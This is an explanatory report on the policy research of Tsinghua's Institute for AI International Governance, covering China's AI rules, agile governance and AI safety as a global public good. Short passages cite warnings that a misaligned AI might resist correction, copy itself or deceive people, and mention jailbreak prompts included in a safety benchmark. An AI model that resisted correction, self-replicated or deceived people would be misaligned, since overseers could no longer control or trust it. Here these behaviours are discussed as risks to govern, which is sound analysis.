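# Research Reports and Policy Recommendations of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance

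## 2020–2022: The institute's founding and its first studies of AI rules

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its staff study how China and other countries regulate artificial intelligence, and they bring Chinese and foreign experts together to discuss it. Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020. Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, heads it. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs its academic committee, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is honorary president.

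In its overview, I-AIIG states an academic aim, to increase Tsinghua's influence in the global study of AI governance, and a national aim, to provide "intellectual support" for China's role in governing AI worldwide. Comparing European and Chinese rules could serve either aim, which is useful context for reading the institute's comparisons.

### People and posts

Xue came from public administration. The podcast host Kaiser Kuo says in *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 interview with Xue, that Xue took his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. From 2000 to 2018 he rose from associate dean to dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, according to I-AIIG's *XUE Lan*. *Lan Xue*, a profile by the journal publisher KeAi, also lists two posts that tie him to the state: counsellor of the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, and chair of the national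 expert committee on AI governance.

Fu Ying and Xiao Qian bring diplomatic experience to the institute. Xiao, a vice dean, worked for the Foreign Ministry from 2003 to 2014, with postings in Russia and the UK, and joined the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature in 2015, according to I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian*. She is also deputy director of a second Tsinghua body, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and Fu belongs to both. Because of this overlap, it is easy to credit one body with the other's work. AI governance is one of four research lines at CISS, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes. CISS, not I-AIIG, runs a Track II dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Track II dialogues are talks between experts who do not formally represent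 their governments. Participants in this one have discussed AI in weapons and in nuclear control, and have written a shared glossary of AI terms.

Most of the early studies list other authors. Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua scholar, co-wrote several. Zeng Xiong and Zhang Hui gave the institute as their affiliation in an article they submitted in October 2022, though Zhang also listed the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre. Jia Kai, Xue's co-author in 2021, was an outside collaborator, although their article appears among the institute's publications. In 2022 he was an associate professor at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu and a researcher at another Tsinghua centre, which studies industrial development and the environment. He had moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University by the time Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warned against modelling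 AI governance on nuclear arms control.

The academic committee gives the institute prestige and some foreign contact. I-AIIG's *Academic Members* includes Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, and Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist known for his work on AI risk. The committee's role is presumably advisory, and membership is not evidence that someone endorsed a given report.

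### What the institute publishes

The publications vary in how closely they reflect the institute's position. Reports under its own name come closest, but few date from the early years. Some later reports have a corporate co-author. Alibaba, which is itself subject to Chinese AI rules, worked with I-AIIG on *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft on global AI governance and a "Chinese approach". Much of the research consists of journal articles, which present their authors' own views. Staff also write for general readers. In December 2020, Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general, published an essay in the magazine *Noema* on how China and the United States could reduce risks from AI.

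Three of the first five entries in I-AIIG's *Research Reports* summarise sessions of its annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. They are useful as records of who attended and what was discussed, but much less useful as research. Song and Luan (2021), in *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance*, reported for the state-run *China Daily* that the 2021 forum drew more than 70 experts from over a dozen countries and had support from the United Nations Development Programme. A vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body used the forum to present the government's approach. Until September 2023 the institute also published a newsletter, which covered AI news and summarised foreign think-tank work for Chinese readers.

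The catalogue's dates are not always reliable. It dates the summary of the 2023 forum to March 2023, nine months before the forum took place.

### Advising the government without speaking for it

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a change in the world, such as a new technology or a public scandal. In the second, Party ideology and the priorities of Xi Jinping, China's leader, determine whether the change counts as a problem. In the third, scholars, companies and journalists argue over what to do, and in the fourth, ministries turn some of their ideas into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. This model is a better guide to Tsinghua's reports than the views of foreign readers, who tend either to treat them as Chinese government policy or to dismiss them as academic talk.

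The institute sits in the third layer. Its scholars can disagree with each other and with a draft rule, and Sheehan found the debate on AI unusually lively by Chinese standards, partly because no ministry had spent decades defending its authority over the subject. But nobody in that layer will promote a policy that contradicts Xi's stated wishes. The institute's work can show which options Chinese experts consider open, but they may hold criticisms that don't appear in it.

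Xue's committee post complicates this, because the expert committee is connected to the Ministry of Science and Technology and its documents, unlike the institute's reports, are official guidance. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, wrote the binding rules of these years, and the science ministry did not even co-sign the two main regulations. Xue's clearest formal channel was therefore to a ministry that had little role in those rules at the time. Informal routes also existed, since the CAC consults outside experts when it drafts rules.

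### The word *anquan*

Mandarin has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Engineers use it when they worry about a system malfunctioning, and officials use it when they worry about foreign access to data or political unrest. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning unclear. It also notes that Chinese policymakers often seem to use "controllable", which frequently appears with *anquan*, to mean national control over AI rather than the technical reliability of a system.

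The meaning of *anquan* varies across the institute's own titles. Xue and Jia's 2021 article deals with *anquan* risks alongside ethics, and the word could be translated there as either "safety" or "security". In March 2023, Zhu Rongsheng and Chen Qi asked in another article whether American AI policy towards China is a power game or a matter of *anquan*, where "security" is surely closer. Anyone who counts mentions of "AI safety" in Chinese documents to gauge fear of dangerous machines has to check what each passage is about.

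### The rules of 2021 and 2022

When the institute opened, China had plans and principles for AI but no major binding regulation on algorithms. In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and rules followed quickly.

The expert committee's Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (September 2021) were the softest of these rules. They offered high-level guidance that people should keep control over AI and bear the final responsibility for it.

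The regulation on recommendation algorithms, finalized on 31 December 2021, imposed real requirements. Sheehan traces it to 2017, when party officials turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because software rather than editors decided what people read. Much of the text therefore concerns control of information. Platforms must promote "mainstream" values and manually intervene in lists of trending topics. Regulators later added protections for workers, after journalists and academics documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food couriers. They also restricted price discrimination and gave users the right to turn recommendations off and to get an explanation when an algorithm greatly affects their interests.

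In November 2022 the CAC and two ministries followed with rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio or video that software generates or alters. Providers must label such content where it might mislead people, register users under their real names, and prompt them to get consent before editing someone else's personal information. The term came from the technology company Tencent, which had promoted it as a milder alternative to "deepfakes". The final rules appeared five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CAC soon judged them inadequate for chatbots.

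### The early studies

The institute's researchers were writing while these rules were being developed, so the timing of each study is a good guide to what it could have affected.

| Date | Authors | Subject | Chinese rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Xue and Jia | AI ethics and *anquan* risk governance: a global comparison and Chinese practice (人工智能伦理问题与安全风险治理的全球比较与中国实践) | Principles; no binding algorithm regulation |
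| April 2022 | Zeng, Liang and Zhang | The EU's regulatory path and its lessons for China (欧盟人工智能的规制路径及其对我国的启示) | Recommendation rules final; deep synthesis rules in draft |
| 2022 | Jiang and Xue | Challenges and a change of paradigm in China's AI governance (我国新一代人工智能治理的时代挑战与范式变革) | As above |
| June 2022 | Zeng, Liang and Zhang | Algorithm governance in Europe and the US, and a comprehensive framework for China | As above |
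| December 2022 | I-AIIG | Research report on China's algorithm governance policies (我国算法治理政策研究报告) | Both regulations final |

Xue and Jia compared Chinese practice, which then consisted mainly of principles, with that of other countries. The first draft of the recommendation rules came out the month after their article was posted.

Zeng, Liang and Zhang made a harder comparison, with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Sheehan calls the Act a horizontal law because it covers AI in general. It sorts uses by risk, banning a few practices, placing heavy duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, and requiring little of the rest. China was writing vertical rules, each for one family of applications. This difference raises the question of whether a regulator can borrow a single duty from the EU law, whose parts depend on a common ranking of risks. Sheehan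 also reports that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European law before they wrote their own rules, but Europe moved too slowly. China's recommendation rules were already final by April 2022, so European lessons could inform only later measures.

In June 2022, the same three authors proposed a "comprehensive" framework (综合治理) for algorithms. Nine Chinese party and state bodies had used the same term in guidance on algorithms in September 2021, so the proposals, at least in their wording, added detail to an official programme.

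Jiang Lidan and Xue went further in their framing, calling for a paradigm change in how China governs AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* dates their article to April 2024, but its number on the institute's website, two places after the April 2022 study of the EU, suggests 2022.

The December 2022 report is the only item in the table published under the institute's own name. Writing about the institute's reports in general, Sheehan calls them sophisticated and says they draw lessons from algorithm governance abroad and make recommendations for China. This praise carries some weight coming from a careful outsider, but it is not evidence that regulators acted on any of the reports.

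In *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理*, written in late 2022, Zhang, Zeng and Liu (2023) argue that Chinese AI governance modernises in a sequence. New ideas about governing come first and guide the building of institutions and skills, which in turn lead to new ideas. They define AI governance as a joint effort by government, society and the market to promote the innovation, production and use of AI and to raise human welfare with it. This definition contains little about restraint. The causal claim is difficult to test because almost any history would fit a theory in which ideas and institutions shape each other.

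Jia, Zhao and Zhou (2022), in *算法全球治理*, examine a more specific problem, the movement of algorithms across borders. They use the example of self-driving cars. A driving model becomes accurate and robust through road tests in many countries, but road data touches on national security, and governments restrict its export. Developers might instead train a model on each country's data within that country, then move the model across borders. Jia and colleagues ask whether governments will allow this, what risks it carries, and whether existing institutions can handle it. Because a trained model can retain traces of its training data, governments that restrict data exports may well want to restrict model exports too.

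I-AIIG's *AI in the War against Covid-19 in China* (2021) presents China's use of AI against the virus as "integrative coordination governance," in which government and private firms design "governance products" together and then deliver them as if on an assembly line. It proposes two indicators, one for how far the partners' motives and capabilities merge and one for how widely the supporting infrastructure reaches. Both measure how the system is organized, so a system could score well on each while doing little for public health, or while helping public health but greatly weakening privacy.

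### Agile governance

Agile governance connects much of Xue's work. It means regulating a fast-changing technology through small, frequent adjustments made in dialogue with the firms concerned. Kuo calls him one of its intellectual architects in Chinese policymaking. Before the institute was founded, a World Economic Forum white paper had defined the term, and in 2019 the expert committee had listed it among eight principles for AI.

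Xue explained the reasoning in an interview with Kuo. Officials ordinarily gather all the evidence, try to leave no gaps, and consult experts and affected parties before issuing a regulation. AI changes before they can finish this process. Xue therefore argued that regulators must move fast and accept that their rules won't be comprehensive or accurate about everything. He also said they must stop treating companies as enemies, and he favored light-touch tools.

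China's algorithm registry shows how this can work. This account of it comes from Sheehan, who calls the Chinese method "iterative". The recommendation rules created the registry as an online database. From March 2022, companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to file information on how they trained and used them, including the datasets, and a self-assessment of *anquan*. When CAC officials met companies about the filings, they reportedly understood little of the technical detail, and company staff fell back on metaphors. That August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*, the CAC published short descriptions of the first 30 algorithms, from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The deep synthesis rules then reused the registry, as did the draft rules for generative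 AI in 2023, so each time officials had a working tool and a little more experience.

This fits Xue's first element well but the others less well. Meetings with officials may be a kind of partnership, but compulsory filing isn't a very light touch, and some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

The main objection to agile governance is that people cannot plan around rules that keep changing. A company that had prepared for the deep synthesis rules of November 2022 faced a new draft on nearly the same subject four and a half months later. Sheehan acknowledges that repeated revision can confuse companies, and reports that Chinese regulators consider this acceptable. It is harder to accept for a small firm without a legal department. Citizens are affected too, since a right to an explanation is of little use to someone who can't tell which rule currently grants it.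 Fast regulation can also be suddenly severe. Kuo's interview discusses whether the 2021 crackdown on Chinese technology companies was a failure of the agile model or another kind of agility.

Defenders can answer that a stable rule gives only the appearance of certainty when the technology it was written for no longer exists. In *Progressive AI regulation*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan (2026) credits China with rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems in place of one overarching law. The deep synthesis rules support this only in part. They took years to develop and were finished five days before ChatGPT's release, too early to account for it. But China supplemented them quickly, with draft rules on generative AI the following April.

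Though sympathetic to agile governance, *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, a 2024 article on agile AI governance in practice, concedes that regulators still lack systematic guidance on how to achieve the agility it describes as a consensus. It adds that hierarchical agencies are by nature poorly equipped for uncertainty. The article proposes sorting AI applications by the features of their industries and matching each class with a set of policy tools. That might also help with the objection, since a firm that knew its class would have some idea of what to expect, provided regulators did not change the classes as often as they have added rules.

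## 2023–2024: Generative AI rules and AI safety as a global public good

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request. That July, it and six other government bodies issued the final version, which softened several duties that developers could hardly have met.

### The measures of 2023

The draft held providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data and their models' output. No developer of a large language model could promise this, because such models generate text by predicting likely words, and some of what they produce is false. If a model produced prohibited content, the provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. The draft also set its own fines.

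The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August. They require providers to take effective steps to improve their data and the accuracy of output, but not to guarantee results. The final version dropped the draft's three-month deadline and separate fines but kept its political limits on content. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, such as a university training a model for research.

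Regulation is heavier in practice than the fairly light regime the final text suggests, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025) by Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing and Singapore that works on AI safety. Developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them, in a process that Concordia compares to licensing. They test the model against a bank of questions that draws on a February 2024 document from the standards committee TC260. Most of that document covers domestic concerns such as discrimination and content that violates "core socialist values", though it also mentions deceptive or self-replicating AI as a long-term risk. Regulators then get access to the model before release, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year.

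Two rounds of approval don't fit well with the light touch that Xue favours. But the process addresses a problem he described at the China Development Forum in early 2024, in remarks translated by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He said regulators and companies play cat and mouse, yet companies may not know what worries regulators most, and regulators may not know what risks a new technology brings. Officials can learn about the models by testing them before release, and companies can see what officials care about from a published list of test topics.

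### The wait for an AI law

China still had no general AI law. In May 2024 the State Council's annual plan listed one as "under preparation". By July, according to Concordia AI, an official in the legislature was signalling a slower approach that would use existing rules flexibly and perhaps add some minor legislation. The need to fill gaps in AI legislation came up again at a national conference on legal affairs in January 2025. Around that time, Concordia AI was still unsure when, or whether, a first draft would appear.

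In his public remarks from 2024, Xue showed little urgency about a comprehensive law. In July he told the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* that China had built a relatively complete system of laws for industrial uses of AI, frameworks for algorithms, computing power and data, and rules for particular settings. Someone with that view could still want a general law, for example to remove overlaps, but would have less reason to hurry.

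At a Shanghai forum that month, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan gave a different reason for a law. She said it should be a "calling card" that explains China's model of AI governance to the rest of the world, according to Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum. She also called China a "leading follower" in AI and said its rules must leave room for the technology to develop while making clear who is legally responsible. A law meant to explain China's model abroad may need different content from one that works in practice, because foreign readers want general principles, while companies need to know which of their existing filings the new law would replace.

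### Xue's complaint about Chinese models

Xue was more critical of the industry than of the rules. In a speech on 1 April 2024, which Geopolitechs also translated, he said China had more than 130 large language models but many were products of "encapsulation" (套壳) and assembly. A company takes a foreign model that anyone can download, builds its own product around it and presents the result as a new model. Some companies then combine several of these models into a larger one. Xue saw limited originality in this and said the gap with the United States had widened.

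Xue blamed American export controls, which had cut off Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. He also blamed the low quality of China's plentiful data, which few firms found it profitable to clean and standardise. Investors, he said, were short-sighted, partly because they feared unstable policy in China's capital markets. The frequent regulatory adjustment that Xue advocates could add to that fear, though in the same speech he asked for governance that was "predictable" as well as agile.

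His diagnosis of a widening gap soon became outdated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) judge in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the model confirmed China's global competitiveness at the frontier. The complaint about encapsulation still matters for regulation. If dozens of registered products share one underlying model, they may also share its flaws, and testing the products one at a time is an inefficient way to find them.

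### The turn to extreme risks

In the April speech, Xue also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, might one day escape control and threaten human survival. This danger had received little attention in the institute's early studies. Xue recalled that in 2020 some technical experts had thought it too early to discuss governance at all, and AGI had caused less concern. ChatGPT convinced many of them that AGI might come much sooner than they had expected.

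Singer and colleagues give a similar account of China as a whole. A small group of Chinese scientists raised the issue in the late 2010s. It then became respectable because of foreign events, including a 2023 international statement on the risk of extinction from AI and that year's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

Xue's most detailed commitment is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper published in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. He wrote it with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and about two dozen others. They included two members of the institute's academic committee, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) sets the English text beside a Chinese translation.

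The paper begins with the speed of AI progress. Technology companies have enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Each year, AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. Companies are also building systems that pursue goals on their own. Training can give these systems the wrong goal because the reward signal rarely captures everything the developers want. A capable system with a wrong goal might resist correction, and the authors think this could end in human extinction.

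They ask large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability and relax if progress slows. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Outside auditors would get access to a model's inner workings from the start of development.

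Xue can support both this plan and agile governance, but there is tension between them. Agile regulators adjust as they learn, whereas a rule that triggers automatically deliberately limits their discretion, because companies will press for leniency when a profitable model is ready. Requiring developers to prove that a system is safe also puts them in a less comfortable position than treating them as partners in dialogue. The *Science* plan seems better suited to irreversible dangers, since people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them. For misleading adverts or unfair prices, small adjustments are probably enough.

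The Chinese translation is weaker than the English text Xue signed. It keeps the warning about extinction but omits the call for regulators to mandate whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The corresponding passage mentions only the registration of key information and the monitoring of model development and supercomputers. The translator may have thought the omitted measures sensitive, or may simply have been abridging, as elsewhere in the text.

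At the Shanghai forum in July, Zhang Ya-Qin suggested spending 10 percent of research and development budgets on safety, less than a third of the paper's target, which he had endorsed in May. Xue also spoke at the forum. According to Concordia AI, he proposed more investment in safety research, without giving a figure, as well as agile governance, industry self-regulation and cooperation between technical experts. Earlier that year he had pointed to civil aviation and nuclear power as models of self-regulation. Both industries have strong government regulators in addition to their voluntary bodies, so they are weak evidence that AI companies could regulate themselves without government oversight.

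At the institute's own forum in Shanghai on 4 July, Yao discussed existential threats and "provably safe" AGI, according to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). He called for basic theoretical research and better ways to test alignment, meaning whether a system's goals match what people intend. Gu Dengchen, a policy researcher at Alibaba, was more sceptical about governance, saying that many of the frameworks under discussion were still only concepts.

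That month, a major Communist Party meeting also called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The official English version translated *anquan* as "safety", where some earlier documents had used "security". In September, TC260 published a framework that listed biological misuse and loss of control among the risks of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* notes that the framework's recommended technical measures included little aimed at those risks.

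### Why call safety a public good?

The scientists answered through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Participants at the first meeting, in Britain in October 2023, called AI safety a global public good. In Beijing in March 2024, participants named five red lines for AI systems: copying themselves without approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and their fellow committee member Stuart Russell convened the September 2024 meeting in Venice with Bengio and Hinton. The Venice statement proposed ways to enforce such limits. National authorities would prepare jointly for emergencies, developers would show those authorities that their systems stayed within the red lines, and new funds would pay for independent research on safety and verification.

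A Chinese *AI Safety as Global Public Goods Working Report* by Wang, Jia, Zhao and others appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, between the Beijing and Venice meetings. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and other Western and Chinese researchers, compared the two approaches in March 2025. Its 16 authors include Matt Sheehan; Jia Kai, Xue's co-author from 2021; and Zhao Jing of Tsinghua's public policy school. A Jia K. and a Zhao J. are also among the first authors of the working report, so the 2025 paper is probably not a fully independent test of it.

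Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and no one can stop others from using it. A stable climate is a public good. Fish in the ocean are not, because a fish that one crew catches is gone for the rest. A satellite network is not one either, because its owner can refuse access.

Public goods tend to be underfunded. Suppose a better safety test costs $10 million to develop and would save five companies $4 million each. Together they would save $20 million, but a company that paid for the test alone would lose $6 million, so each waits for another to pay. Countries can reason the same way about safety research. Rivalry makes the underfunding worse, because a government may fear that if it funds safety research, its competitor will spend its own money on more powerful AI instead.

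The problem does not always arise. If one of the five companies stood to save $12 million, it would pay for the test whatever the others did. The United States or China might likewise fund safety alone if it considered a catastrophe damaging enough. Blomquist and colleagues accept this possibility but warn that powers acting separately may still drive each other to race.

They also show that the Venice statement and the working report describe different public goods. The Venice scientists mean safety protocols and verification methods, while Wang and his co-authors mean the ability to govern AI, which countries would build by sharing knowledge and learning from each other's policies, with many kinds of organisation taking part. They treat safety as one part of good governance, alongside reliability and fairness. Governments could accept this version more easily because it does not require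 anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors, but without inspections it would also do less to stop a dangerous system.

The public-good argument also depends on what "safety" means. In its draft on global AI governance, the institute lists "safe and trustworthy" AI among the key issues of the next three to five years and expects no quick agreement on a definition. It distinguishes risks to human survival from ordinary risks, and dangers in the AI system itself from dangers that arise when people use it. The public-good argument is strongest for risks to survival, which would affect every country. It barely applies to much of what Chinese regulators test under the heading of *anquan*, such as whether a chatbot respects core socialist values, because this does not make people in Brazil or Kenya safer.

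### Shared knowledge can spread danger

Some work that makes AI safer also makes it more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding how a model reaches its answers help overseers spot problems, but they can also help engineers build a more capable model. A government that shares such tools with a rival may give away an advantage, and a company can present ordinary product research as safety work.

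According to the paper, incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and testing protocols can be separated from advances in capability, but research on alignment and on making systems more reliable is harder to separate.

SciSafeEval, a test that researchers led from Zhejiang University published in October 2024, shows that a single piece of work can fall on both sides of the line. Concordia AI describes it as a set of 31,840 questions in chemistry, biology, medicine and physics, on subjects such as toxic compounds, viruses and addictive drugs. Some questions use ordinary language, and others use scientific notations for molecules, proteins and genes. The test also includes "jailbreaks", inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Ten institutions in China, Australia, Britain, the United States and Singapore took part.

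The test seems close to an ideal public good, because laboratories in Singapore and Beijing can both run it without using it up or paying to write the questions again. But the jailbreaks in it could also help someone get a model to explain how to make a poison. Developers can also train a model on the published questions until it scores well on them but remains unsafe in other situations.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only part of the material. For a test like this one, an independent body could keep the most hazardous questions secret, run them on any developer's model and return the score. Wei Kai, who directs AI research at a government-backed institute in Beijing, told the Shanghai forum that outside testers already provide a public good by lowering companies' safety costs. But companies would have to put a lot of trust in the tester,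 and American and Chinese companies might not trust the same one.

### Who should pay

Only a few companies and countries build the most advanced AI, and there is a clear moral case that they should make it safe. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a shared global good will blur this responsibility, since a good that benefits everyone can easily end up with no one responsible for it. Companies might also invest less if they must pay for safety research and then give away the results.

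These are good reasons to use the label carefully, but it still applies. Everyone benefits from clean air, and governments still fine factories that pollute it. The *Science* paper similarly puts the burden of proof on developers. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety began with national or local rules and became international later, which suggests that states can hold their own companies to account without waiting for a treaty.

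Fairness to poorer countries is more difficult. Xue told *Xinmin Evening News* that, by one analysis, AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the UN's development goals. If that is even roughly right, safety rules that delay the use of AI also delay real benefits to countries short of doctors and teachers. Those countries did little to create the risks of frontier AI and have little say over it. Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties, but unequal ones.

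For AI this might mean strict tests for the few companies at the frontier, with money and training for everyone else. Poorer countries cannot be left out altogether. Blomquist and colleagues compare part of AI safety to disease control, where the weakest link matters because an outbreak anywhere can spread. Other parts depend on a single breakthrough, such as a method for proving that a system is safe, which a rich country could fund and give away.

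### Power or security

This argument depends on whether China and the United States will cooperate. In 2023, Zhu Rongsheng and Chen Qi asked whether power or security drives American AI policy towards China. If Washington restricts chip exports mainly because it fears military use, inspections or agreed limits might ease that fear. If it wants to stay ahead of China more generally, no assurance about safety will be enough, and Beijing has reason to suspect that proposals for joint safety rules are another way to hold China back. American officials can ask the same question about China's motives. The two explanations are also hard to separate, since a lead in AI brings both wealth and military strength.

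In April 2024, Xue argued that humanity's problems require more cooperation between the two countries, and he questioned whether the American policy of tight controls on a small number of technologies was really so narrow. At the Shanghai forum in July, he acknowledged that the two governments may have expected different things from their official talks on AI. Concordia AI also reports Sheehan's proposal for "safety in parallel", which would require less of the two governments. Experts would exchange good practice, and each country would act at home without waiting for its leaders to agree.

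Events in 2024 gave some support to modest hopes for cooperation between China and the United States. At the UN, China co-sponsored an American resolution on trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping other countries build AI capacity. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of these steps required either country to share a safety technique or let the other inspect a model.

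## 2025: The annual report and its case for measuring AI governance

In November 2025 the institute published *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance*, a ten-page review of the year in AI that ends with four recommendations. The most ambitious is a common, quantified framework for assessing how well countries govern AI. The cover lists the location as Melbourne, Australia, where Tsinghua University hosted the annual forum that month with the University of Melbourne and universities in Singapore and Hong Kong.

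The report names no authors and has no reference list, which makes its strong claims hard to assess. For example, it states that highly autonomous AI has shown tendencies towards deception and self-replication, but readers can't tell which experiments the institute has in mind or how contrived the test conditions were.

A companion report, *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure* (2025), has the same date. The institute published *Promote AI Governance under the Principles of Extensive Consultation and Joint Contribution* (2024) in December 2024. Its title echoes the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". The institute also issued outcome reports for its 2024 forum and, in February 2026, for its 2025 forum.

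### Busy but ineffective

The institute argues that AI is spreading through society faster than anyone is learning to govern it, despite an unprecedented number of summits, plans and declarations. It calls this "superficial prosperity". The UN's new dialogue and scientific panel on AI can advise but not decide. The G20 has mostly produced statements of principle, and the international AI summits have produced voluntary commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments weakened the safety agenda of the earlier meetings and disagreed publicly. The institute thinks these non-binding statements do some harm because they create an "illusion of action".

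The annual report lists events as evidence but does not measure their effects. Better evidence came the following year from *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. Some 126 of the governments had committed to responsible AI. But the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases where a policy framework was active, and in 45 percent of such cases in the Global South.

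That supports the institute's claim of a gap between words and results. It gives less support to the complaint about non-binding statements, which fits international bodies better than national governments because some governments have passed binding laws. Adams and colleagues credit the EU's AI Act alone with about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since their first edition. The institute's own review mentions new laws in Japan and South Korea.

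In October 2026 Xue was more hopeful, writing that global AI governance had moved that year from forming consensus to building institutions. This is consistent with the 2025 report, since a new institution can be as ineffective as a declaration.

### Four contradictions

The institute traces the gap to four contradictions. One is that AI keeps changing while rules need to be stable. Agile governance responds to the same problem, and the institute's remedy, which it calls adaptive governance, is similar. Regulators would set up sandboxes, in which a company tries a new product under real but controlled conditions, so that both sides learn whether it works and complies with the rules. They would also encourage "pre-emptive" standards, which means building safety, ethics and fairness into the technical standards for AI as engineers write them.

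These two tools are hard to combine because a sandbox delays the final rule until there is evidence, whereas an early standard fixes requirements before there is much. A wrong guess is expensive to undo once companies have built products around it. Sandboxes also suit products that a company can withdraw, such as a diagnostic tool on trial in three hospitals. They would be less useful for a model that anyone can download and keep, and the institute warns of growing misuse of such models.

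Officials also tend to see development and governance as opposites, so they put off regulation until the industry has grown. The institute calls this opposition artificial. It is partly right, because low trust slows the adoption of AI, and a hospital is more likely to buy a properly tested system. But the two aims sometimes do conflict, since a developer that must spend four months on safety tests will release its model later than one that doesn't have to. The institute acknowledges this conflict when it describes the EU's "Digital Omnibus", a package that simplifies the AI Act and data protection rules, as a way to free companies to innovate. None of its recommendations explains how to choose between the two aims when they conflict.

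Competition between states makes cooperation harder. The institute argues that once governments treat AI as a strategic asset, they loosen domestic rules to move faster and build alliances abroad around standards that suit them. It recommends that rivals hold regular talks on safety, alignment and basic science, where they have common interests. Alignment is a questionable choice, given the "safety-capability paradox" that Blomquist and colleagues describe. Emergency plans and testing protocols would be easier to start with.

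The last contradiction is between complex risks and weak tools. Governments lack a common "yardstick" for turning broad agreement into standards they can check, and measurement is meant to provide one.

### Voluntary pledges

The institute also wants scientists and industry bodies to play a larger part in setting technical standards and safety limits. It wants companies to turn their voluntary pledges into commitments that outsiders can audit, which is sensible because a company can easily sign a pledge that nobody can check and break it with few consequences.

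But the institute doesn't apply this standard consistently. Its summary complains that voluntary initiatives have failed to become enforceable safety limits. One page earlier, the institute praises leading Chinese companies for signing the China AI Safety Commitment Framework in 2025 at a session hosted by CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It writes that the signing moved Chinese AI safety governance from advocating principles towards "practical implementation".

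It doesn't say what the companies promised, who checks on them, or what happens if one breaks its promise. The two passages are compatible if the Chinese pledge is a first step towards an audited one, but then a foreign company's unaudited pledge deserves the same credit.

### What measurement is supposed to achieve

The institute expects four benefits from a common framework. Governments would work from the same facts and misjudge each other less. Each country would learn whether it has "strong technology, weak regulation" or good governance but too little innovation. Published scores would draw public and private money towards neglected work, such as safety technology and help for poorer countries. Common criteria would help regulators recognise each other's standards, which would lower costs for companies working across borders.

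The second of these, a diagnosis for each country, is the most convincing. A ministry that learns its citizens cannot challenge automated decisions knows what to fix. But it learns this from a profile of the country's strengths and weaknesses, and a ranking adds little.

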